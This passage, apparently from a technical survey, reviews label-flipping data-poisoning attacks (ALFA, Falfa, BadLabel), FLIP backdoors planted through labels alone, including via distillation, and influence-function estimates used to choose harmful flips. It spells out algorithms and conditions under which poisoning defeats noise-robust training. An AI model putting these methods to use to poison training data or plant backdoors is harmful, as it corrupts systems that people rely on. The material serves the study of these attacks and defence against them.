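This measure can also mislead, because it counts the flips needed to reach 50% error and ignores the error before any flips. On covtype with an RBF kernel, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of 200 labels, or about four. But 13 random flips were also enough, so the classifier must have had little accuracy to lose. Xiao and colleagues plot its error on an axis that begins at 35%. With a linear kernel on the same data, ALFA needed about 45 flips.

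Weak starting classifiers may also explain part of the contrast between the kernels. Xiao and colleagues attribute the contrast to the way an RBF kernel spreads the points sparsely through an infinite-dimensional space, so that each flip moves the boundary more. That would make an RBF classifier easier to damage even if it began with a low error, as it did on the artificial data. On the acoustic dataset, though, randomly flipping 6.3% of 100 labels was enough with the RBF kernel, compared with 38.5% with the linear one. The share of flips needed with the RBF kernel also tended to rise as the training set grew, as one would expect if more data made the clean classifier more accurate and therefore harder to damage.

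Treating 50% error as the worst outcome also favours ALFA. With large budgets, furthest-first flipping pushed the RBF error on a9a, connect-4 and letter above 50%, while ALFA kept it near 50%. Xiao and colleagues count this in ALFA's favour, since reversing the predictions of a classifier with 60% error would make them right 60% of the time. But a victim unaware of the attack would not reverse them, and so would make more mistakes under furthest-first flipping.

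### Longer searches against tuned classifiers

In 2015 Xiao, Biggio and colleagues repeated the comparison and added their three other searches, which used continuous labels, boundary tilting and correlated clusters. On artificial data they halved the share of flipped labels to 10% (20 of 200 points). Correlated clusters still raised the RBF classifier's error on the parabolic pattern from 2.5% to 21.75%, again close to twice the share of flipped labels.

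They then attacked SVMs on five real data sets, using 500 examples from each. They chose the penalty on training errors and the RBF kernel's width parameter, γ, by cross-validation, whereas the 2012 experiments fixed γ at 1. Correlated clusters raised the RBF classifier's error to almost 50% on dna and seismic. ALFA and the tilting method did about as well on acoustic and ijcnn1 with far less computation. To illustrate the overall pattern, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues report that with 20% of labels flipped, all four searches raised the error to nearly 50%, while with random, nearest-first and furthest-first flipping it hardly reached 30%.

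In 2012, ALFA needed to flip 7 or 8% of 200 labels to reduce RBF classifiers to guessing on the acoustic, ijcnn1 and seismic datasets. The larger share needed in 2015 is consistent with the suspicion that the earlier attack seemed to need fewer flips because the classifiers were untuned, although the training sets were also larger in 2015. Furthest-first flipping was again strong against linear SVMs. It was not very effective against the tuned RBF classifiers, which suggests that distant flips often have little effect on a flexible boundary.

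These results also limit the scope of earlier theoretical work, which recommended bounded kernels, such as the RBF kernel, because they cap the effect of any single corrupted training point. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that the cap helps against an attacker who can move inputs anywhere. An attacker who only flips labels leaves the inputs unchanged, and can bend a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

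### Victims the attacker cannot see

In all these attacks, the attacker knew the victim's learning algorithm and its settings. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2017) removed this knowledge but still gave the attacker the training data. Their attacker chooses flips against a substitute model and hopes the same flips damage whatever model the victim trains.

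The attacker starts from a classifier with weights w\* that would suit the attack. To spoil accuracy in general, the attacker can train it on the data with every label reversed. To change particular predictions, the attacker trains it on those inputs with the desired answers. The flips should then turn the substitute's weights w towards w\*, so the objective is the cosine of the angle between them:

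maximise w·w\* / (‖w‖‖w\*‖), with at most r flips.

As in ALFA, Zhao and colleagues let each flip indicator take any value from 0 to 1. They move the indicators in the direction that increases the cosine, scale them back to fit the budget, flip the labels with the largest indicators, retrain, and repeat. They compute the direction from w = Σ aᵢyᵢ′xᵢ, where aᵢ is the dual weight of point i and yᵢ′ is its current label. A small change in yᵢ′ changes w by aᵢxᵢ per unit.

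This is an approximation because it treats the dual weights as constants, although they also depend on the labels. The continuous method of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues accounts for how these weights change with the labels. With an SVM, the approximation also misses points well beyond the margin, because their dual weights are zero. Zhao and colleagues started from random indicators and kept the best of 50 runs, which probably made up for some of this.

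On 100 artificial points, flipping 20 labels was enough to bring five kinds of classifier very close to the attacker's chosen boundary. The attack picked largely the same points for all five, mostly extreme ones, so flips chosen against one model could work against another. Zhao and colleagues then used five public data sets to test attacks computed on five substitute models against eight victim models. Attacks computed on linear substitutes worked significantly better than those computed on non-linear ones. A plausible reason is that flips that turn a straight boundary affect large regions of the data, whereas flips against a flexible model may depend on how its boundary bends around a few points.

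"Black-box" in the paper's title therefore refers only to the model. Someone who can mark emails as spam but has never seen the provider's collection of emails could not compute these flips directly.

### The same idea with a neural network

Neural network classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* (Chang, Dobbie and Wicker, 2023) adapts ALFA's objective to cross-entropy in an attack named Falfa.

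The change simplifies the ranking. Let mᵢ be the clean network's score for point i, positive when the network predicts the correct label, and let mᵢ′ be the score after retraining. Under the logistic loss, flipping label i adds log(1 + exp(mᵢ)) − log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) to the loss, which equals mᵢ. ALFA's ranking value, the extra loss before retraining minus the extra loss after it, becomes mᵢ − mᵢ′ for every point. Falfa therefore ranks highest the points whose scores fell most when the network was retrained on the previous set of flips. It starts with a random set of flips, then alternates between retraining the network and choosing a new set.

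Chang and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in ten tabular data sets with about 450 to 1,600 training examples each. Random flips lowered accuracy by an average of 1 percentage point. Falfa's flips lowered it by 2.3 to 11.6 points, with an average of 7.6, and ALFA's by 3.2 to 10.9, with an average of 7.4. Each attack ranked first or tied for first on seven data sets. Chang and colleagues ran ALFA with an RBF SVM and Falfa with a neural network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of flips.

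Falfa's clearer advantage was speed. It took 22 seconds to ALFA's 406 on the slowest data set, but 5 to ALFA's 7 on the quickest. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to Falfa's smaller linear programme, since ALFA doubles the data set. But when all flips count equally toward the attacker's limit, both attacks can solve that programme by sorting, so a better implementation of ALFA would lose little time on it. Falfa also needed only about two rounds, compared with more than five for ALFA.

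The training accuracy is more worrying for a defender. Random flips lowered training and test accuracy at similar rates, so a defender could detect the noise from the poor fit. Under Falfa and ALFA, test accuracy fell but the network still fit the flipped labels well. On the hardest data set, the fit even improved as the attacker flipped more labels.

### Flips chosen afresh in every epoch

An attacker who takes part in training can do more than one who only supplies a finished set of labels. In distributed training, participants use their data to compute gradients, which are changes to the model's parameters, and an attacker can send false ones. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how close label flips can come to doing the same damage. Its experiments used logistic regression, not neural networks, on images of digits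 and everyday objects.

With labels of 0 and 1, the gradient of the loss is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of label 1. Flipping one of N labels therefore adds or subtracts xᵢ/N. Label flips are weaker than false gradients because the attacker can only add or subtract a fixed vector for each example they control. To do the most harm in one step, the attacker computes the direction Δ in which honest training would move, then makes the actual step go as far against Δ as possible by giving label 1 to controlled examples with a negative Δ·xᵢ and label 0 to the other controlled examples.

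With a limited budget, the published version of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's algorithm can choose badly, although they describe it as provably optimal at each step. It takes the examples with the lowest Δ·xᵢ first. Suppose the attacker may flip only one of two labels, and the first example has Δ·xᵢ = −1 and label 0 while the second has Δ·xᵢ = 5 and label 1. The algorithm flips the first label, although flipping the second would disturb the step five times as much. The claim of optimality holds when the attacker may set every label they control.

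Flipping 0.1% of the labels in each epoch (one pass through the data) cut accuracy in two-class tasks by about 6%, and flipping up to 25% kept the model at the level of guessing. In ten-class tasks, flipping 5% cut accuracy by between 10 and 19%. For the same number of flips, an attacker who could access many labels but flip only a small share of them did more damage than one who could access few labels but flip a large share, because wider access offers more vectors to choose from.

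The 0.1% figure applies to each epoch separately. In every epoch, the attacker sees the current parameters, receives a new random share of the data and chooses which labels to flip, while the earlier flips revert to the correct labels. Over the 200 epochs of training, up to 20% of the examples could carry a wrong label at some point. An attacker who submits labels once, before training, does not have this opportunity. If a learner minimizes the number of mistakes on fixed labels, and some rule fits the correct labels perfectly, flipping 0.1% of the labels could cause errors on at most 0.2% of the training points.

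Random flips on similar models provide a baseline. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from each of two ten-class collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels, which requires no knowledge of the data. With 5% of labels flipped, logistic regression lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy on digits and 1.9 on clothing. At 20%, it lost 7.1 and 5.0 points, and a linear SVM lost 5.0 and 6.0. A random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, never lost a full point.

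Khan and Abusaqer conclude that the linear models are far more sensitive to flipped labels. Their experiment supports this for random flips, but it used a single random seed and doesn't show how a forest would perform under flips chosen to harm it.

### Deep networks and training methods built for noise

Researchers have developed many methods for training deep networks on noisy labels, and have tested them mostly on noise that no attacker designed. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested eleven of these methods on chosen flips.

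BadLabel keeps a score for every combination of image and class. It trains a network on the correct labels for 120 epochs. In each epoch, it adds a small multiple of the logarithm of the network's probability for that class to the score, then rescales. An image's lowest-scoring class is therefore one to which the network gave a low probability throughout training. BadLabel flips the images with the lowest scores overall, giving each the label of its lowest-scoring class. This is close to furthest-first flipping, but with more than two classes. BadLabel does not predict how the victim's network will respond to the flips.

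Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. These are the best test accuracies that standard training and three of the eleven methods reached at any point in training:

| Training method | 20% random | 20% BadLabel | 40% random | 40% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 58.8% |
| DivideMix | 96.2% | 84.8% | 95.1% | 58.4% |
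| SOP | 96.2% | 85.0% | 95.6% | 66.3% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 48.4% |

At 40%, the special methods had lost most of their advantage over standard training, and ProMix did worse than using no protection. Networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, so many of these methods treat a low loss early in training as a sign that a label is correct. BadLabel's flips reverse this order because they form clusters of similar images with the same wrong label. The network learns these clusters first, so methods that rely on low loss keep the flipped labels.

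With 20% of the labels flipped, ProMix lost only 2.4 points under BadLabel compared with random noise. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, another method, RoG, scored higher under BadLabel (70.6%) than under random noise (66.7%). These results are less uniform than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they write that BadLabel degrades all the methods by a large margin. The methods failed most consistently when at least 40% of the labels were flipped, a share that few outsiders could control.

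Zhang and colleagues also found a weakness in the attack. Early in training, the flipped labels have low losses, but they are more sensitive than correct labels to a small change in the direction that raises the loss. A version of DivideMix that uses this difference to separate flipped labels from correct ones reached 86.7% accuracy when BadLabel had flipped 40% of the labels.

An attacker needs all the images and correct labels to compute BadLabel's flips, but does not need to know which training method the victim will use. The same flipped data set harmed methods that work in quite different ways.

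### A backdoor planted through labels alone

Until 2023, researchers generally believed that an attacker had to change the training inputs to plant a backdoor. In the usual method, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the target label, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that label. When Khan and Abusaqer put a small white square on 5% or more of their training images, the network assigned at least 96.7% of test images with the square to the attacker's class. Someone who collected their own images and outsourced only the labelling seemed safe from this attack.

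*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presented FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor in a network by changing only training labels. No training image contains the trigger that activates the backdoor. The attack works because training data affect a network only through the parameter changes they cause, and ordinary images with wrong labels can together cause nearly the same changes as images with the trigger.

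The attacker trains a private network with a conventional backdoor and records how its parameters change. The attacker then searches for labels on the unaltered images that would push a network along a similar path. During the search, a label can be split between several classes. At the end, the attacker turns the labels that lean most strongly towards a wrong class into ordinary flips. Matching short stretches of the path avoids the main difficulty of the bilevel problem, which is tracing each label's effect through all of the victim's training.

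When 1,000 labels in CIFAR-10 (2% of the total) were flipped, the trained model assigned 99.4% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's class, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%. A simpler attack, which flips the labels of the images that most resemble the trigger, did worse on both measures.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) independently reproduced the main result. The attack flipped 1,500 labels (3%) and used a trigger that adds a faint wave pattern to the whole picture. Over three runs, the network classified 99.7% of truck pictures with the trigger as deer, compared with 0.1% without the flips. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

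Dey and Islam did not reproduce the result for a second trigger, a small patch of black and white pixels. They obtained 32.4% success in a single run, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9% with 1,500 flips. The two teams may have used different triggers. Jha and colleagues describe a three-by-three-pixel patch at each corner of the image, whereas Dey and Islam's version changes nine pixels in all, the size of one such patch.

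The flips are also concentrated in one class, which the 3% figure doesn't show. FLIP doesn't require the attacker to choose images from one class, but Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on pictures of trucks, and 1,209 of the 1,500 new labels were "deer". CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so about a quarter of them had a wrong label. An attacker among many crowd workers would need to control the labels for a large part of one class, even though the flips are a small share of the whole data set.

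In their main experiments, Jha and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training images, the network's architecture and the training settings. They also tested attackers with incomplete knowledge of each and report that the attack weakened only gradually. FLIP therefore depends less on full knowledge of the data than the attacks on SVMs do, but the attacker still needs enough similar images to train the private network.

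Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a user trains a new "student" network on clean images, with a "teacher" network's predictions as labels. Practitioners had regarded this as a way to remove backdoors, and Jha and colleagues found some support for that view. A conventional backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time in their teacher worked 0.2% of the time in its student. They then adapted FLIP to this setting, where the attacker can split each label between classes instead of flipping it outright. The student learned the backdoor from those labels, although all its training images were clean.

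## How influence functions estimate the effect of a changed label

ALFA measures the effect of a set of flips by retraining the model. To measure how each single label affects one chosen prediction this way, an attacker would have to retrain once per training example, or 55,000 times for a standard collection of handwritten digits. Koh and Liang estimate all of these effects from one trained model. They use the influence function, a tool from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers used it to study the effect of single observations in small data sets. One typical experiment had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

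### Giving one example slightly more weight

Let θ be the list of a model's p parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on an example z. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where L includes any regularisation. At the minimum, the gradient ∇R(θ̂), which lists the slope of R in each parameter, is zero. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε and train again. The new parameters θ′ minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), so they satisfy

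∇R(θ′) + ε∇L(z, θ′) = 0.

Solving this equation exactly is as much work as retraining. If ε is small, though, θ′ lies close to θ̂, and a first-order expansion around θ̂ can replace each gradient. Write Δ for the change θ′ − θ̂, and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The condition becomes

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + ε∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0.

The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because training had reached the minimum. The term with ε∇²L contains the product of two small quantities, ε and Δ, so it is negligible beside the others. What remains is HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂), or

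Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Dividing the change in the parameters by ε gives the influence of z on them, I(z) = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that R is strictly convex (curved upwards in every direction, so that it has a single minimum and H has an inverse), that training has reached that minimum, and that the change in weight is small. Deep networks break at least the convexity assumption, and few people train them all the way to a minimum.

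### From the parameters to one prediction

An attacker cares about predictions more than parameters. By the chain rule, extra weight on z changes the loss at a test example z_test at the rate

−∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The rightmost term, ∇L(z, θ̂), is the training example's pull on the parameters, which is weak if the model already fits the example well. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The change is smaller in directions where the training loss curves steeply, an effect Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. The test gradient ∇L(z_test, θ̂) converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

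Without H⁻¹, the formula would measure the similarity between the two examples, weighted by how badly the model fits each. Koh and Liang demonstrate the problem with a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative inner product. As a result, every training 7 seems to help the model recognise a test 7 when H⁻¹ is left out, although many turn out to be harmful when it is included.

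### Swapping an example for an altered copy

Suppose someone replaces z with an altered example z′. In terms of weights, z loses 1/n and z′ gains 1/n. The two effects add up to first order, which gives

θ̂′ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n)[I(z′) − I(z)] = −(1/n)H⁻¹[∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)].

In at least one version of their paper, Koh and Liang put a minus sign before the 1/n that precedes I(z′) − I(z). The derivation gives a plus, because the weight moved onto z′ is positive, and their own formula for small changes to an image is consistent with the plus. The mistake is easy to make because the formula for removing a training point does have a minus sign there. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) has the same reversed sign in its formula for changed labels. An attacker who used the formula with the reversed sign would choose the label flips that help the victim.

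The formula does not require z and z′ to be similar. Koh and Liang point out that moving weight from one to the other is a smooth change even if the examples differ discretely, as two labels do. A flip therefore counts as a small change when a single example carries little of the total weight. Koh and Liang also say that analogous equations hold for changes in y. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote out the version for a flipped label, in which z′ has the same input as z and the opposite label.

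### What a flip does in logistic regression

In logistic regression the score is θᵀx, and with labels of ±1 the model gives label y the probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The gradient of the loss is

∇L(z, θ) = −σ(−yθᵀx)·yx.

The factor σ(−yθᵀx) is the probability that the model assigns to the label opposite the recorded one. If the model is 95% sure of the recorded label, the example's gradient is scaled by only 0.05, and removing the example changes the model very little.

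After a flip, the same example pulls in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.95. The total change in the pull is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. If the model had been 60% sure, the change would be 0.4 + 0.6, which is again 1. In general,

∇L(x, −y) − ∇L(x, y) = [σ(yθᵀx) + σ(−yθᵀx)]·yx = yx,

whatever the parameters are. *DIVINE* (2021), a paper about choosing training examples that help people understand a model, derives this identity. The estimated effect of the flip on the parameters is then −(1/n)H⁻¹yx.

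If we ignore regularisation, removing the example has an estimated effect of −(1/n)σ(−yθᵀx)·H⁻¹yx on the parameters. Flipping its label moves them in the same direction, but 1 + exp(yθᵀx) times as far. This factor is 2 for an example on the decision boundary, about 21 if yθᵀx is 3, and about 149 if it is 5. An attacker who used removal scores to choose flips would therefore overlook examples that the model fits confidently, although flipping them may do great harm.

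Koh and Liang's comparison of 1s and 7s happens to include the right formula for flips. To show that each factor matters, they plotted a variant of their influence score without σ(−yθᵀx), and found that it overestimated the influence of many training images. For removal it does. Apart from the constant −1/n, however, that variant is exactly the estimated effect of a flip on the test loss:

(1/n)·σ(−y_test θᵀx_test)·y_test·y·x_testᵀH⁻¹x.

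The factors that involve only the test example are the same for every training example, so an attacker can rank all the labels by y_test·y·x_testᵀH⁻¹x alone. A flip raises the test loss if this number is positive. The number can be negative even for a training example of the same class as the test example, in which case the flip would make the model more confident in the correct answer for the test example. ALFA's first pass ranks examples by how confidently the model classifies them, whereas influence ranks them by how flipping their labels would affect the loss on the chosen test example. The model's confidence in an individual training example affects the influence score only through that example's small contribution to H.

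### Why a flip is easier to estimate than a removal

Flipping an example's label from y to −y adds yθᵀx to its logistic loss. This term is linear in θ, so the flip changes the gradient of the training loss but not its Hessian at any given θ. Removing an example also removes its contribution to the Hessian, and the influence estimate ignores that change.

In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing examples. They trained logistic regression models on five data sets of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, and retrained. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect, because H still includes the curvature contributed by the removed examples. Their correction divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h, the example's leverage, is the fraction of the curvature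 in its own direction that comes from the example itself. The corrected estimates closely followed the results of retraining. The correction matters most when there are few examples per parameter and little regularisation.

A Newton step takes more computation but accounts for the change in curvature. It fits a quadratic to the new training loss at the old parameters and moves to the quadratic's minimum. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) derived how much this improves accuracy when training examples are removed in logistic regression. They assumed normally distributed inputs with d features, and took both d and the number of removed examples, k, to be much smaller than the square root of n. For randomly chosen removals, the error of the Newton step grows like kd/n². Its distance from the influence estimate grows like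 (k^1.5·d^0.5 + k^0.5·d^1.5)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. For a single removal, the influence estimate's error is therefore larger by a factor of roughly √d, or about ten with 100 features.

For label flips in logistic regression, this distance is zero because the Hessian does not change. The influence estimate and the Newton step are therefore the same vector, however many labels are flipped. The only remaining error arises because the curvature of the logistic loss varies as the parameters move. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem covers removals, so it does not establish how quickly this error grows with the number of flips.

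### Least squares, where the estimate is exact

Under the squared loss, a flip changes the gradient by 4yx, again regardless of the parameters. The curvature does not vary at all, because the loss is quadratic, so the last source of error disappears and the influence estimate is exact. Linear algebra gives the same result. With X for the matrix of inputs and y for the vector of labels, the trained parameters are

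θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

which is linear in the labels. Flipping label i changes θ̂ by exactly −2yᵢ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵢ, and the effects of several flips simply add up.

This requires λ to stay fixed. In their experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ in proportion to an estimate of the label noise, which they calculated from how badly an unregularised model fits the labels. Flipping labels worsens the fit and so raises λ, which means the parameters are no longer linear in the labels. On the four training points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, flipping the two outer labels raises the squared loss from 0.4 to 3.6, so a λ set by this rule would become nine times as large.

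The same four points show how the formula works. The clean slope is 0.6, and the Hessian is (1/4)·2·(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 5. For the point at x = 2, the gradient of the loss is −2(1 − 1.2)·2 = 0.8 with the correct label and −2(−1 − 1.2)·2 = 8.8 with the flipped one. The difference is 8, which equals 4yx. The estimated change in the slope is −(1/4)·(1/5)·8 = −0.4, so the predicted slope is 0.2, the same as retraining gives. With the reversed sign, the formula would have predicted a slope of 1.

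The table compares estimates with retraining for this model and for logistic regression on the same points, with λ = 1. (Without regularisation, the logistic slope would grow for ever, since a line separates the classes perfectly.)

| Labels flipped | Least squares: estimate | Least squares: retrained | Logistic: estimate | Logistic: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | – | 0.71 |
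| One inner | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| One outer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Both outer | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.37 | −0.22 |

The logistic estimates have the right sign and order, but they overestimate the change by about 10% for one outer flip and 16% for two. The logistic loss curves most sharply where the predicted probability is near one half. As the flips push the slope towards zero, the training loss therefore curves more sharply than it did at the clean slope, and the parameters move less than the estimate implies. Flipping two of the four labels is also a large change, so this is a severe test.

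The effect of removing a point is harder to estimate, even under the squared loss. If we delete the point at x = 2, the slope rises from 0.60 to 0.667, but the influence estimate is 0.64. The point's leverage is 4/10, and dividing the estimated change of 0.04 by 1 − 0.4 gives the correct change of 0.067. Flipping this point's label would lower the slope, but deleting the point raises it because the clean line's score there is 1.2, above the label of 1, so the point was pulling the slope down.

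With the hinge loss of an SVM, the effect of a flip depends on where the point lies relative to the margin. The gradient is −yx for points inside the margin or on the wrong side, and zero for points beyond the margin on the correct side. A flip therefore changes the gradient by 2yx if the point lies inside the margin, but only by yx if it lies beyond the margin on either side.

### Calculating influence without building the Hessian

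For a small model, a computer can build H and invert it directly in on the order of np² + p³ operations. This is manageable with a few thousand parameters, and the inverse can be reused for every later estimate. On a laptop processor, Yang and colleagues took 19 to 300 milliseconds per test example to rank all the labels in training sets of about 7,000 to 21,000 examples. But for a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries.

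Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian H. They first compute the vector s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), which depends only on the test example. The estimated effect of flipping any label is then −(1/n) times the inner product of s with the change in that example's gradient. For logistic regression, this is −(1/n)·y·xᵀs. Computing s is slow, but it is done only once, and each label then requires a single inner product.

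The compute-intensive step requires only products of H with a vector v. Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. A program could approximate it by computing the gradient at two nearby points and subtracting. Koh and Liang use an exact method that takes about as long as computing a gradient. They combine these products in two ways.

One method, conjugate gradients, treats the inversion as an optimisation problem. The vector H⁻¹v is the t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, because the gradient of that expression, Ht − v, is zero there. Each step computes one product Ht over the whole training set, which takes time proportional to np. The exact answer takes p steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

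The other is stochastic estimation, also known as LiSSA. It starts from u₀ = v and repeats

uⱼ = v + (I − H)uⱼ₋₁.

If H were 0.5 and v were 1, the sequence would run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2, which is 1/0.5. If H were 3, it would run 1, −1, 3, −5 and diverge, so the user must first scale the loss down until the largest curvature is at most 1. Each step needs less computation because it replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly chosen example, which equals H on average. Koh and Liang repeat the sequence several times and average the results. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) gives the computation per step as order p with a small random batch, compared with order np for conjugate gradients.

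The method can be slow even though each step is quick. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied the stochastic method to BERT, a language model, after freezing eight of its twelve layers and cutting the training set to 10,000 examples. Scoring those examples for one test input still took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

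Users also had little guidance on the scale, the batch size and the number of steps. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, derive all three from the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (the largest curvature in any direction) and its trace (the sum of the curvatures). They use a version of the Hessian that cannot have negative curvature. The batch must be larger than about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the batch is too small, as it can be when Koh and Liang use one example at a time, the method can fail to converge even with a scale that suits the full Hessian, because the loss on a single example can curve much more sharply than the average loss. The required batches are still small. For the image network ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, Klochkov and Liu recommend batches of at least 5 images and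 200 steps. For the language model Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, they recommend batches of 200 tokens (pieces of text) and 2,000 steps. These figures assume a particular amount of damping (a constant added to the curvature in every direction). Less damping would require more steps.

### Checks against actual retraining

Koh and Liang tested their estimates by removing training examples one at a time, retraining, and measuring the change in loss on a misclassified test example.

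Koh and Liang began with a model that meets the assumptions, logistic regression on ten classes of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, both with conjugate gradients and with the stochastic method. The stochastic method used ten repetitions of 5,000 steps, so it sampled fewer images in total than the training set contains. A single repetition was noisier but still found the most influential images.

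Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network that broke two of the assumptions. It had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had directions of negative curvature. They used only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the images because they had to retrain the network many times. They added damping of 0.01 to make the Hessian invertible. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

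Incomplete training does limited harm to influence estimates. If the gradient of the training loss at the current parameters is a nonzero vector g, a Newton step after reweighting an example moves the parameters by roughly −H⁻¹g plus the usual influence term. The extra term is the same for every example, so it does not affect their ranking. It also helped that Koh and Liang retrained from the existing parameters, because starting again from random ones can lead a network to a different solution even on identical data. A correlation of 0.86 does not rule out errors of scale, because it would be the same if every estimate were half as large as it should be.

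Han and colleagues ran a rougher check on BERT by removing the 10% of training examples whose influence most favoured each prediction. The model's confidence fell by an average of 6.0% in a sentiment task and 11.6% in a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% in the sentiment task and left it almost unchanged in the other. These results support the influence ranking for large groups of examples, but not the estimates for individual ones.

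For an SVM, Koh and Liang had to repair the loss first. The hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so it has no curvature except at the corner between them. Calculated directly, H therefore contains little beyond the regularisation, and the estimates were considerably too large. They replaced the hinge, in the influence calculation only, with the smooth function

t·log(1 + exp((1 − yθᵀx)/t)),

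which approaches the hinge loss as t shrinks towards zero. With t = 0.001, the correlation with actual retraining was 0.95 for the 100 most influential examples, and with t = 0.1 it was still 0.91.

All of these experiments remove examples rather than flip their labels, and those by Koh and Liang cover only the examples with the highest estimated influence. In logistic regression, these tend to be examples that the model fits badly. The selection therefore tends to leave out examples that the model fits well, for which a flip differs most from a removal.

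Yang and colleagues tested changed labels by training regularised logistic regression on five data sets: loan applications, film reviews, graded essays, hate speech and tweets. For each test example, they ranked the training labels by how much flipping each one was estimated to change the predicted probability. They selected labels from the top of the list until the summed estimates were enough to reverse the prediction, then flipped those labels and retrained. When the method proposed a set of flips, retraining reversed the prediction in 87% of cases for hate speech, 80% for loans, 68 to 75% for reviews and tweets, and only about half for essays. In every failure, the summed estimate must have been larger than the true effect. Because the method stops at the first total that crosses the threshold, even a slight overestimate, like those for logistic regression on the four points, can make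 it fail.

Working with probabilities instead of scores adds another error. Lowering a score from 3 to 0 reduces the probability from 95% to 50%, a fall of 45 points, but a straight-line estimate from the starting point gives a fall of only 14. This may be one reason why the method found no set of flips for 39% of the loan applications. Yang and colleagues state that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can "always" reverse a prediction, which does not fit that result.

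Their comparison with removal supports the role of the missing factor. On clean training data, changing a prediction with the better of two removal methods required deleting an average of 440 loan applications, 637 film reviews or 412 hate-speech examples. Changing it by flipping labels required an average of 67, 139 and 49 flips, respectively.

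## Attacks guided by influence, and where the estimates fail

Koh and Liang used influence estimates to attack an image classifier. They altered the pixels of a few training images too slightly for a person to notice, and left all the labels unchanged. Rosenfeld and colleagues later used influence to choose which labels to flip.

### Changing images and leaving labels alone

Koh and Liang started with Inception v3, a large image network already trained on other pictures, and retrained only its last layer on 1,800 photographs, half of dogs and half of fish. This amounts to logistic regression on the features (numerical descriptions) that the earlier layers produce, so the assumptions behind influence functions largely hold. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

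For each of the 591 test images, the attack looks for a change to the training set that would reverse the prediction. Differentiating the influence formula with respect to the pixels of a training image shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss on the test image. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction and retrains the last layer, and it does this 100 times. After each step, it pulls the pixels back so that they still round to the original 8-bit values and the picture looks the same to a person. Because of this rounding, saving the altered picture in an ordinary 8-bit file would also erase the changes, a practical obstacle that the paper does not discuss.

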